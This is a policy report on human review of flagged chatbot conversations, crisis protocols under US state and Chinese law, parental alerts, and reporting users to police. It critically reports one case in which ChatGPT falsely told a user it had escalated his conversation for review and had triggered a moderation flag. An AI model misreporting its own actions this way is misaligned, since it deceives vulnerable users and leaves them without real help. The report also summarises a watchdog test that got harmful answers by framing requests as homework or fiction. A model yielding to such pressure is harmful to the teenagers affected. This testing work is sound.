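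A company that wants to know how many real cases its filter discards won't find out by reading a random sample of 1,000 discarded flags. The filter discards about 990,000 flags a week, and only one in 11,000 is real, so staff would most likely find no real cases in the sample and might conclude that the filter was working well. They would learn more from reading the discarded flags that the filter came closest to keeping. They could also write realistic test conversations and count how many reach a reviewer.

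The company can also loosen the filter. If the filter kept 95% of real flags and 3% of false ones, reviewers would get about 30,900 flags, 855 of them real, and the work would take about 129 people. The 84 additional reviewers would help find 45 more dangerous users every week, which seems worthwhile for a business of this size. Removing the filter would find another 45, but would take about 4,000 more people.

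All these staffing figures are based on reviewers reading for 40 hours a week. Allowing for breaks, training and meetings, 30 hours is more realistic, which raises the number of reviewers needed from 45 to 60.

If the company hires too few reviewers, the queue grows quickly. Thirty reviewers, each reading for 40 hours a week, would get through 7,200 of the 10,800 weekly flags. After four weeks the backlog would be two weeks' work. If they read flags in order of arrival, they would not see a threat to do something on Friday until well after that day had passed.

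OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A woman the article calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI has hired many more people to read chats for product improvement than for safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to report that people read users' chats, including sensitive personal ones, to improve OpenAI's models. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, reports that there are hundreds of these contractors. Judging the quality of an answer probably takes less training than judging a threat, so OpenAI couldn't simply move them to the safety queue. Still, OpenAI will find it hard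 to argue that it can't afford a few dozen more people to read chats for safety when it can pay hundreds to read them for product improvement.

### Why people cannot review every user in distress

The calculation assumed 1,000 real cases, but OpenAI's estimates of users in distress are hundreds of times higher. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. In its October 2025 post on the analysis, OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people.

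Small measurement errors matter a lot in estimates this low. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted 0.03% of users as showing signs of psychosis or mania, over 40% of its total would be mistakes. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

Even if the true number of suicidal users were half the published estimate, people could not review all their conversations. A perfect detector would send reviewers 600,000 users a week, and spending 10 minutes on each user's conversations would take 2,500 full-time staff. At the published estimate, it would take 5,000. Better software can't solve this, because a perfect detector already raises no false alarms.

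Any help most of these users get will therefore come from the chatbot's replies. A company should save its reviewers for cases where a person can do something that software shouldn't do alone. For example, OpenAI says it uses both software and trained reviewers to look for signs of serious self-harm before it alerts a teenager's parents. A mistaken alert could damage the family, and the teenager could die if a real risk is missed.

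### Severity levels and deadlines

Reviewers should work through the queue in order of risk rather than order of arrival. OpenAI mentions "structured criteria" for rating risk but doesn't list them. The scheme below is an invented example for a public chatbot run by Larkspur, the developer in the previous section.

| Level | Typical case | A person opens it within | Who may close it |
|---|---|---|---|
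| Urgent | A threat with a target and a date; a suicide attempt under way | 15 minutes | Two reviewers, one of them senior |
| High | Repeated talk of hurting a particular person, with no date | 4 hours | A senior reviewer |
| Moderate | Violent fantasies with no target | 3 days | Any trained reviewer |
| Low | Apparent fiction, history or news | No deadline | Software, with staff checking a sample |

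The deadlines should run from when the software flags a conversation. If they run from when a reviewer opens the case, a company can meet them all while flags sit unread for a week.

Deadlines make understaffing visible. A head of safety who can show that 30% of high-level cases missed the four-hour limit has a much better argument for hiring than one who says the team feels stretched. But reviewers under time pressure will be less careful, and closing a case is the fastest way to deal with it. Larkspur should therefore also measure how often a second reader would have kept a closed case open.

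The 15-minute limit is expensive even if urgent cases are rare, because somebody has to be on duty all the time. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 30 hours, keeping one reviewer on duty takes six people and keeping two takes twelve. A ten-person start-up with a companion app can't manage that. It could pay an outside firm to cover nights or restrict what the app does when nobody is on duty.

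### Repeated flags on one account

Many warning signs are weak individually. A system that reviews each message separately can mark dozens of them as low priority without anyone noticing that they all came from the same user.

A lawsuit against Google alleges that the company flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it, according to the legal scholar Anat Lior in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* Gavalas, a young man in Florida, took his own life in October 2025 after what his father's complaint describes as a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot, Gemini. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, similarly alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged his messages repeatedly and that no meaningful intervention followed, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI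 Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, which represents the family.

Both are plaintiffs' accounts. "Sensitive content" is a broad label, and some of the flags may have concerned nothing dangerous. But 38 flags in 35 days would justify having a person read the account's history, even if each flag was weak.

Larkspur could require that three flags of any level in a week raise the case by one level and send the whole account to a reviewer. The numbers are arbitrary, and the rule would escalate some novelists' accounts. But an account could no longer collect 38 flags without a person seeing them together.

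A heavy user may have written hundreds of thousands of words, so reviewers will need help with the reading. OpenAI has a tool that might be adapted for this. It writes "safety summaries", notes that carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next so that ChatGPT can take them into account when it responds. OpenAI reports that in more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. With those scores, a summary would be a good guide to which passages to read, but a reviewer should still read them before banning or reporting anyone, because the summary may misstate what the user wrote.

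Lawsuits like these may also lead companies to flag fewer conversations, because a flag is evidence that the company had a warning. Lior worries that a legal duty to act on warnings would give companies a reason to monitor less. She suggests a narrow duty to warn, which would apply only once software has flagged a user's behavior and people have reviewed it. That would limit false reports, but much of the incentive to monitor less would remain, because a company could avoid the duty by employing very few reviewers. The duty would work better alongside a minimum standard for monitoring.

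### Who may close a case

A user whom the company wrongly bans will appeal, but nobody objects when a reviewer wrongly closes a dangerous case, because the user is happy to be left alone and the potential victim doesn't know about it. The company may not discover the mistake until someone has died. Closing a serious case therefore needs more checking than a ban does, although a manager may instinctively check bans more.

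A second reviewer is the simplest check. In the earlier example, 810 of the 10,800 weekly flags are real. If reviewers wrongly close 10% of those, they miss 81. Having a second person read every closed case would take about 42 more reviewers, and would cut the 81 errors to about eight if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated. In practice, the benefit will be smaller because both readers will misjudge some of the same ambiguous conversations. Seeing the first reader's conclusion would reduce the benefit further, so the system should hide it until both have decided. Larkspur's scheme limits second readings to urgent cases to save money. This leaves a gap at the high level, where one senior reviewer can close a case alone, so Larkspur ought to have someone re-read a sample of those cases.

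Deciding when to involve clinicians is harder. Lior points out that predicting violence is difficult even for trained mental health professionals, and reviewers are not clinicians. But a company can't have a psychiatrist review every flagged conversation, and a psychiatrist who has only a transcript can't examine the user. It makes sense to consult one when the decision depends on a clinical question, such as whether a user who reports hearing a voice give orders is likely to obey them. A threat that includes a name, a date and a weapon doesn't need a clinician's opinion before someone acts on it, and waiting for one could use up the time that the detector saved.

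### What the case record should contain

The record should let a stranger reconstruct the decision. For the man who threatened his former boss, it might read:

> Version 14 of the violence classifier flagged the conversation on Tuesday at 21:42 with a score of 0.91. Reviewer 27 opened it at 21:50 and read all of it, along with six earlier conversations that mention the employer, but did not review voice chats. The user made a threat against a former boss, set for Friday, and asked about the staff entrance. Two weeks ago, he named the office and mentioned a gun purchase. But the reviewer found no earlier threats, and the user could be expressing anger about losing his job. Reviewer 27 rated the case urgent, and reviewer 31 agreed at 22:01. The case was passed to the on-call manager at 22:03. The manager suspended the account and called the police at 22:20, and the reasons are attached.

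The "Not read" and "Points the other way" entries protect reviewers later, though reviewers in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. After an attack, everyone who looks at the file knows what happened, and the gun seems like an obvious warning. The entries record what the reviewer could see at the time and why a reasonable person might have hesitated. They also help the next reviewer, who can start with the unread voice chats.

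A closed case needs a record too, even if the record is only two lines. Otherwise the reviewer who gets the next flag on the same account won't know that a colleague dismissed the last one, or why. The record should quote only the passages relevant to the decision, because copying a user's whole history into the file creates a second privacy problem.

### Limits on reading private chats

People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and crimes. In the calculation above, 12 of every 13 people whose chats a reviewer opens were flagged by mistake, even after the second filter. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information, but doesn't specify the limits. It also has reviewers work in secure systems and requires them to keep the information confidential.

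In one workable design, the reviewer sees a conversation in stages, starting with the flagged exchange and the messages around it, without the user's name. The reviewer must write down a reason before opening older conversations, and can see the user's identity only after a decision to act. The system blocks copying and logs every page the reviewer views, and someone outside the team checks the logs for staff who have looked up a celebrity or a former partner. These steps take time, so in urgent cases, such as a threat to act that night, the system could open everything at once and have an auditor check the reason the next day.

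Companies should also separate safety review from reading for product improvement, as in Project Lily. Users may accept one and object to the other, and a privacy notice that mentions only "human reviewers" doesn't distinguish them. As of 2025, Google's notice for Gemini allowed human reviewers to read some chats and Google to keep those chats, detached from the user's account, for up to three years. Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety classifiers had flagged them. Even if different people do the two jobs, a contractor rating answers will eventually read a plan to kill someone. Contractors need a button that sends such chats to the safety team, and instructions to use it.

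OpenAI plans to restrict access much further. In a post about its dispute with The New York Times over user data, OpenAI said it was developing client-side encryption, which would make private conversations inaccessible even to the company. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a "small, highly vetted team". This would protect the great majority of users, whose conversations don't need review. It could also deprive reviewers of the surrounding conversation and the pattern over time, which OpenAI described in its April account as essential to judging a flag. That depends on how much the software can pass on with an alert, which is probably the most important choice in the design.

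### When a user tries to raise the alarm

Some of the best warnings come from users. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a form of mathematics that could take down the internet (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). When he realized what had happened, he tried to report it through the chatbot so OpenAI could protect other people.

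ChatGPT told Brooks that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it replied that the conversation had set off a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. None of this was true. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the nearly million-word exchange and found that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and has no access to the system that flags conversations. The replies were so convincing that Adler, after four years at the company, briefly wondered whether he was mistaken.

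A false promise like this is worse than no answer, because a user who thinks the company is looking into a problem has no reason to report it another way. Brooks also contacted the company's support staff, without success. Adler recommends that OpenAI staff its support teams with people trained to handle such experiences. He also argues that OpenAI's existing safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation.

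A flag alone might not have helped, because Brooks threatened nobody and broke no obvious rule. A reviewer who asked only whether a user had violated policy or might carry out violence, the two questions in OpenAI's April account, would probably have dismissed the case. Reviewers need a category for users who are losing touch with reality, and a way to help them short of a ban.

The ordinary reporting route has problems too. OpenAI promises on its help page that software and trained experts will review users' reports of harmful content. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that most reports went unanswered. Someone may have read those reports, but the people who sent them can't tell. An automatic receipt with a case number would at least confirm that a report had arrived.

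A company can give its chatbot a function that sends a conversation to the review queue with the user's consent. Without that function, the company should train the chatbot to tell users that it can't report anything and direct them to the reporting form. Either way, testers should ask every new version to report a conversation, and then check whether anything reached the queue.

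## Responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm

Because staff cannot review most conversations about suicide, a crisis protocol must specify in advance how the chatbot replies and when a person gets involved. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws of some kind by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS). The laws of California, New York, Oregon, Washington and Connecticut show the main differences in what a protocol must contain.

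### What five state laws require

All five laws require a chatbot to answer suicidal statements with a crisis referral, such as to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. The laws differ in how well the company must detect such statements, what the chatbot must do if the user continues, and how much the public learns.

| Law and start date | Detection | If the user continues | Protocol made public | Yearly count of crisis referrals | Who can sue |
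|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 1, 2026) | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | No extra step | Yes | Sent to the state from July 1, 2027 | Injured users |
| New York companion law (November 5, 2025) | "Reasonable efforts" | No extra step | No | None | Attorney general |
| Oregon SB 1546 (January 1, 2027) | Evidence-based methods, for ideation or intent | Further intervention, based on clinical best practices | Yes | Posted on a public website | Injured users |
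| Washington HB 2225 (January 1, 2027) | "Reasonable methods", including for eating disorders | No extra step | Yes, in the app too | Published with the protocol | Attorney general and injured users |
| Connecticut SB 5 (January 1, 2027) | Evidence-based methods, for a clearly indicated risk | Referral to mental health services, based on clinical best practices | Yes | None | Attorney general |

New York requires the least. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) calls for reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but the company does not have to disclose its protocol. The attorney general can still seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, according to the archived text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). In California and Oregon, an injured user can claim the greater of actual damages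 or $1,000 per violation.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) sets the most demanding requirements for how a chatbot responds. The chatbot must provide a link to 988, or to a youth peer-support line if the company identifies the user as under 25. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must take a further step, which the company must design using clinical expertise. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires a similar second step. A chatbot that only repeats the same phone number to someone who has already ignored it would probably breach both laws.

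Connecticut's protocol must also cover imminent physical violence. The law exempts a company that supplies a model to others, to the extent the company doesn't alone decide how the model reaches users. A start-up that builds an AI companion on someone else's model therefore can't assume the supplier will handle the crisis protocol. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is the only one of the five laws to require detection of eating disorders, and it lets either software or a person respond.

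These laws differ on whether they cover a general assistant like ChatGPT. New York and Oregon regulate systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The other three use broader definitions. JCOTS finds the distinction between companions and general chatbots meaningless for policy because the harms come from technology and design features that both share. A company that runs one chatbot nationwide would do better to meet the strictest rule on each point than to argue about definitions state by state.

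### The yearly counts

Only California requires companies to send the state a count of their crisis referrals. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), companies tell the Office of Suicide Prevention how many they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office posts the data online. Oregon's bill originally required companies to send the count to the state health authority, but the Oregon Legislative Assembly amended it so that companies post the count themselves.

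California's first reports are due from July 2027 and appear to cover 2026. Washington's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and also refers to the preceding calendar year, so its first figures seem to cover 2026 too. A company that hasn't logged its crisis referrals this year may be unable to reconstruct the number.

The number of crisis referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, issued 40,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its users might be in more distress, or it might have more users. Its detector might have become more sensitive. Or an engineer might have set the chatbot to repeat the hotline number in every reply, which would raise the total because the laws require a count of notifications, not people.

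According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to undergo regular outside audits and to report how often suicidal ideation came up, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it. Lawmakers dropped both requirements. The figure for cases prompted by the chatbot would have been particularly useful because it measures the product's behavior rather than its users'. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, recommends reporting false alarms, missed cases and the time it takes to hand a user over to human help. Those figures would let outsiders begin to judge how well a protocol works.

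### What counts as an expression of suicidal thought

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how clinicians place suicide risk on a spectrum rather than dividing people into suicidal and not suicidal. The spectrum runs from self-harm that relieves emotional pain, with no wish to die, through passive ideation (a wish to be dead without any intention to act), to active thoughts of suicide, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. People move in both directions, sometimes within one conversation, so a risk level that software assigns at the start may be wrong twenty minutes later.

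A user may show warning signs of suicide without mentioning death. They may say they feel like a burden or cut off from everyone, and one psychological theory holds that the two feelings together can lead to a desire for suicide. Many people who say such things are not suicidal. The strongest predictor is a previous attempt or self-harm, but a chatbot usually has this information only if the user mentions it.

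The statutes differ in which user statements they cover. Oregon's phrase "ideation or intent" arguably includes a passive wish to be dead. Connecticut's law covers statements "clearly indicating a risk", which probably excludes a vague remark about being a burden.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by having the chatbot ask users directly whether they are thinking of suicide. Crisis hotlines do this as part of a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which people without clinical training can learn. After asking, the responder persuades the person to accept help and directs them to it. A user's answer to a chatbot can clarify an ambiguous statement. In a false alarm, the user is then asked one unnecessary question, which is far less harmful than an unnecessary call to a parent. The threshold for asking should therefore be much lower than for any other step.

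Larkspur's protocol might begin like this, though clinicians should write and test the actual wording:

| What the user expresses | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Feeling like a burden, or general hopelessness | Asks directly about suicide and keeps listening |
| A wish to be dead, with no plan | Gives a crisis referral and continues the conversation |
| A plan, or more suicidal thoughts after a crisis referral | Urges the user to contact a crisis counselor now, asks who could be with them tonight, and alerts a reviewer |
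| An attempt under way | Gives the emergency number first, in short sentences, and sends an urgent alert to a reviewer |

### Whether "evidence-based" detection exists

None of the statutes defines "evidence-based methods". In Oregon and Connecticut, the phrase applies to detecting what users say. California requires evidence-based methods for "measuring suicidal ideation", even though companies report the number of crisis referrals. That requirement looks like a leftover from the version of the bill under which companies would have counted ideation.

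Hanson argues in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* (Future of Privacy Forum, July 2026) that no method meets the standard at scale. The article says there are no known "scalable, highly accurate or universally validated methods" for predicting suicide or self-harm outside strict clinical settings. It describes pilot studies in which chatbots responded well to explicit statements but inconsistently to passive ones. In one test, the chatbot treated the message "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen" as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

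Hanson gives no sample sizes or error rates for the pilot studies, so the example shows that chatbots can miss passive statements but not how often. A larger study found a similar weakness at intermediate levels of risk. McBain and colleagues (*Psychiatric Services*, 2025) had 13 clinical experts sort 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. Between the extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish one level from another. The study measured which questions chatbots would answer, which is related to but different from recognizing a suicidal user, and companies have since replaced the models it tested.

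Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* cites a UCLA study in which language models detected forms of distress that existing methods often miss. Even if chatbots overlook passive statements in ordinary conversation, a model whose only task is to detect risk may catch what the same model misses while answering a question. Companies can run a separate detector alongside the chatbot.

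Hanson's argument is strongest against prediction, because no company could comply if "evidence-based" meant predicting who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. According to Techdirt, about half of the people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks or month.

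But the Oregon and Connecticut laws require companies to detect what a user has expressed, which is easier, and companies can test how well they do it. Clinicians can label a set of conversations using the Columbia scale, a standard tool for rating the severity of suicidal thoughts and behavior. The company can then count how many of the conversations labeled as suicidal its detector finds. The labels will be imperfect. In work OpenAI published in October 2025, clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies to users in distress were desirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

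A detector's overall detection rate depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose a detector catches 98% of explicit statements and 40% of passive ones. It catches 92% overall if nine in ten test cases are explicit, but only 69% if half are. A company could truthfully publish the higher figure while its detector missed most of the users Hanson is worried about. A regulator that wants to give "evidence-based" some meaning could start by requiring separate miss rates for explicit and passive statements, measured again for each new version of the detector.

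### Whether to continue the conversation

Hanson notes that none of the new state laws sets a point at which the chatbot must end the conversation. It is usually better for the chatbot to refuse particular content, such as information about methods, and keep talking to the person. Ending the conversation is tempting for a company because it prevents the chatbot from saying anything worse, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself do harm by abandoning them.

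California's reporting requirement is worded too broadly. Companies must report their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that asks a user how long they have had suicidal thoughts. The clause on the protocol itself is aimed at suicidal content and requires a crisis referral, so a court would probably not read the law as banning supportive conversation. A cautious lawyer might still advise a company to have its chatbot give only the hotline number.

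Techdirt makes a broader version of this argument, drawing on an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. It argues that companies can't predict which conversations will precede a death, so if they face liability for those deaths, they will protect themselves by pushing the 988 hotline at any sign of sadness or refusing to discuss mental health at all. Some users already know about the hotline and find the suggestion shaming or frustrating. They may stop talking or move to a service with fewer protections. Miers and Yeh propose shielding companies from some liability so that they can invest in better detection and routes to human help.

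People value these conversations. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In another study, of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and over 92% of those found the advice helpful. Both findings are self-reported, and neither shows what would have happened without the chatbot. The people most seriously harmed by a chatbot would also be the least likely to answer a survey.

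California's SB 243 lets people sue only over an injury that results from a violation of the law, so Techdirt overstates its reach in describing liability for any provider whose conversation someone later links to harm. A company with a working protocol has a defense under SB 243 even when a user dies, although other laws may still apply. The second steps in Oregon's and Connecticut's laws also discourage the defensive behavior Techdirt fears, since a chatbot that gives out a hotline number and ends the conversation can't offer the further help they require.

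Fear of lawsuits is still a problem while the standards are this vague. A general shield from liability would protect careless companies along with careful ones, so a narrower safe harbor seems better. It could protect a company that publishes its protocol, tests it against cases labeled by clinicians and follows it. Hanson also calls for clearer safe harbors, and for human reviewers for cases that software may miss.

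### When to bring in a person

China made the most ambitious proposal. Its draft rules on human-like AI services would have required an employee to take over the conversation whenever a user expressed an intention of suicide or self-harm (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this "a striking and logistically complicated requirement".

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that it had about 1.2 million such users a week. Talking to each of them for half an hour would take 600,000 hours a week, which is 20,000 counselors each spending 30 hours a week in conversation, before allowing for busy nights. The counselors would also need far more training than reviewers do, because a clumsy reply to a suicidal person can make things worse.

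The final rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, contain no such requirement. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, describes two levels of response. If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as self-harming or attempting suicide, the company must intervene, for example by providing assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Presumably, software can carry out the intervention.

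Under China's rules for AI companion and emotional interaction services, the fine for a violation that endangers life or health and causes harm is about $15,000 to $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to companies based outside China.

China was probably right to drop the human takeover. A stranger who suddenly replaces the chatbot may frighten a user who chose software because no human was listening. A company can get most of the benefit by offering to connect the user to a trained crisis counselor, which the user can accept or refuse. Its own staff should step in for decisions that affect people outside the conversation, such as whether to alert a parent.

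### Telling a parent or a named contact

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's. When its reviewers decide to alert a parent to a risk of self-harm, the parent gets a warning but not the conversation.

*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested how well this works. Researchers created four accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. Between October 13 and 16, 2026, they used each account to ask the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation for each one. A third of the questions were about suicide and self-harm, and the rest were about eating disorders and substance abuse.

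The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received no warning, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. No parent received a warning about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of the first answers on that subject to be harmful.

Across all three subjects, the group judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. It then spent up to 20 more minutes pressing ChatGPT on each of the other 71, often by presenting the request as homework or fiction. By the end, 98 of the 120 attempts had produced a harmful answer. This measures how well the safeguards hold up against a persistent user, not how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group doesn't apply its method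 consistently across AI products.

Two parents received alerts and two didn't, but four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. The result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The questions were the same on all four accounts, so they can't explain why only two parents were alerted. The cause could be the software, the reviewers or the delivery of the message, and only OpenAI can find out which.

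Brinsa reports that in another test, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, through its Youth AI Safety Institute, did get an alert about disordered eating on a paid account. Only older accounts with several weeks of sensitive chats produced alerts, while testers could discuss suicide on new accounts for up to an hour without triggering one. The British and Irish alerts came on accounts only days old, so account age can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI could settle much of this by running hundreds of test accounts itself and publishing how many alerts arrived and how quickly.

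More alerts would not always be better, because a teenager who expects every dark remark to reach a parent will stop making them to the chatbot, and some teenagers are in distress because of a parent. Larkspur could alert parents when a reviewer finds a plan, an attempt or repeated self-harm, and let the chatbot respond to passing thoughts without an alert. It should explain this rule to the teenager when the accounts are linked, and warn them before it sends an alert unless the warning would increase the danger. If the chats suggest abuse at home, the reviewer needs to be able to contact another adult or a child-protection service.

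For adults, the equivalent is a contact whom the user has named. China requires companies to ask for a guardian or emergency contact when users register. This gives the company someone to call, but people tend to enter whoever comes to mind, and a partner may later become an abusive ex-partner. It would be better for companies to let users choose a contact, explain what would trigger a call, ask the contact to agree, and remind users every few months to check their choice. Many adults would never name anyone, and for them the company would have only the conversation to work with.

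### The conflict with health-privacy law

To detect suicidal thoughts, a company has to infer something about a user's mental health. Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data-privacy law both restrict the use of inferred health data. Those two states therefore require chatbot companies to infer information that they also regulate as sensitive. Washington's chatbot law does not exempt companies from the My Health My Data Act.

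Companies can reasonably argue that detection itself doesn't require separate consent. Washington's privacy act allows a company to collect health data without separate consent when necessary to provide a service the consumer has requested. The chatbot law forbids offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, so detection is arguably necessary to provide one. No court has tested this argument because the chatbot law doesn't take effect until January.

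The argument gets weaker as the company does more with the data. Showing a user a hotline number requires only a momentary inference. Keeping a risk label on the account for two years, or training a new detector on the conversation, is much harder to describe as necessary. Alerting a friend discloses the information to someone else, so the company should get the user's consent when the user names that friend as a contact, not during a crisis. The yearly counts create little difficulty, because a company can count crisis referrals without recording who received them.

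Training the detectors is harder to reconcile with privacy. Hanson explains that federal health-privacy rules let organizations share clinical records after removing 18 kinds of identifier, but this often removes context that a model needs to learn from. Keeping more context makes it easier to identify the patient. Laws that let people withdraw consent, such as Vermont's H 814, could also remove the most relevant people from the training data. Companies can fill part of the gap with conversations written by clinicians and data from paid volunteers, but neither will fully capture how people write when they believe nobody is reading.

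### Why companies have kept these cases from the police

None of the five state laws requires a company to call the police about a suicidal user. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Miers and Yeh write that chatbot providers generally don't call the police in these cases and that users speak more candidly as a result.

A police visit can also be dangerous, and Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns about emergency intervention, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a call will end in involuntary psychiatric detention. A chatbot company may not know where the user is, and it is not bound by the professional duty of care and enforceable legal limits that apply when clinicians call the police.

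If 3.5% of high-risk people die by suicide over two years and the risk is spread evenly, about one in 3,000 will die in any given week. Police would have to visit about 3,000 people to reach that one in time, and many of the others would not confide in a chatbot again.

Calling emergency services is easier to justify when a user says they have just taken an overdose, because an ambulance may save their life and the loss of privacy matters much less. OpenAI partly recognized this in September 2025, when Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm. There seems to be little reason to give an adult in the middle of an attempt less help. A company could limit emergency calls to attempts under way, ask for an ambulance before the police where local services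 allow it, and have a senior reviewer approve each call within minutes.

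## Deciding whether to report a user to the police

When a user threatens someone else, the person in danger usually doesn't know about the conversation, and the company may be the only one able to warn them. But the user may be writing fiction, and a report could send armed police to the user's home. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but mostly lets them decide whether to report threats of violence.

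### What companies must report and what they may report

Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that runs a national tip line and passes reports to the police. They must also report apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sex. The duty starts when a provider learns of the material or conduct, and providers don't have to search for either. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for knowingly and willfully failing to report, and up to $1 million for doing it again. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the tip line between January and June 2026.

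Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse images they find on their services to a national tip line, but no federal statute requires them to report a user's threat to kill someone. One reason for the difference is that an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, and software can often recognize it, whereas judging a threat means predicting what a person will do. Another is that every image report goes to the tip line, while a company reporting a threat has to work out where the user lives and which police force to call.

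Companies may report threats voluntarily. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids the providers it covers from disclosing what their users write, but a provider may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The act doesn't set safety standards for this decision, as 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) points out. The act also defines the authorities as American, so a company that relies on the emergency exception may have to report a threat in Canada through the FBI.

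Courts haven't settled whether the act covers chatbots. On December 3, 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The ruling was about sealing chat logs in a lawsuit, so another court could decide differently. If the act doesn't apply, companies have more freedom to contact the police. But the child-abuse reporting law borrows the act's definitions of a provider, so chatbot companies might then have no duty to report under that law. Congress could prevent this by naming them in the reporting law.

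Canada's federal privacy law for businesses gives a company two ways to report a user. The company may disclose personal information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must then inform the user in writing without delay, which is awkward when the user is the suspect. The company may also, on its own initiative, give a government institution information that it reasonably believes relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. The second option doesn't require notice, so it suits most threats better.

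In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets a company share personal data to protect someone's life, or to pursue a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. Its preamble cites reporting possible crimes to the authorities as an example.

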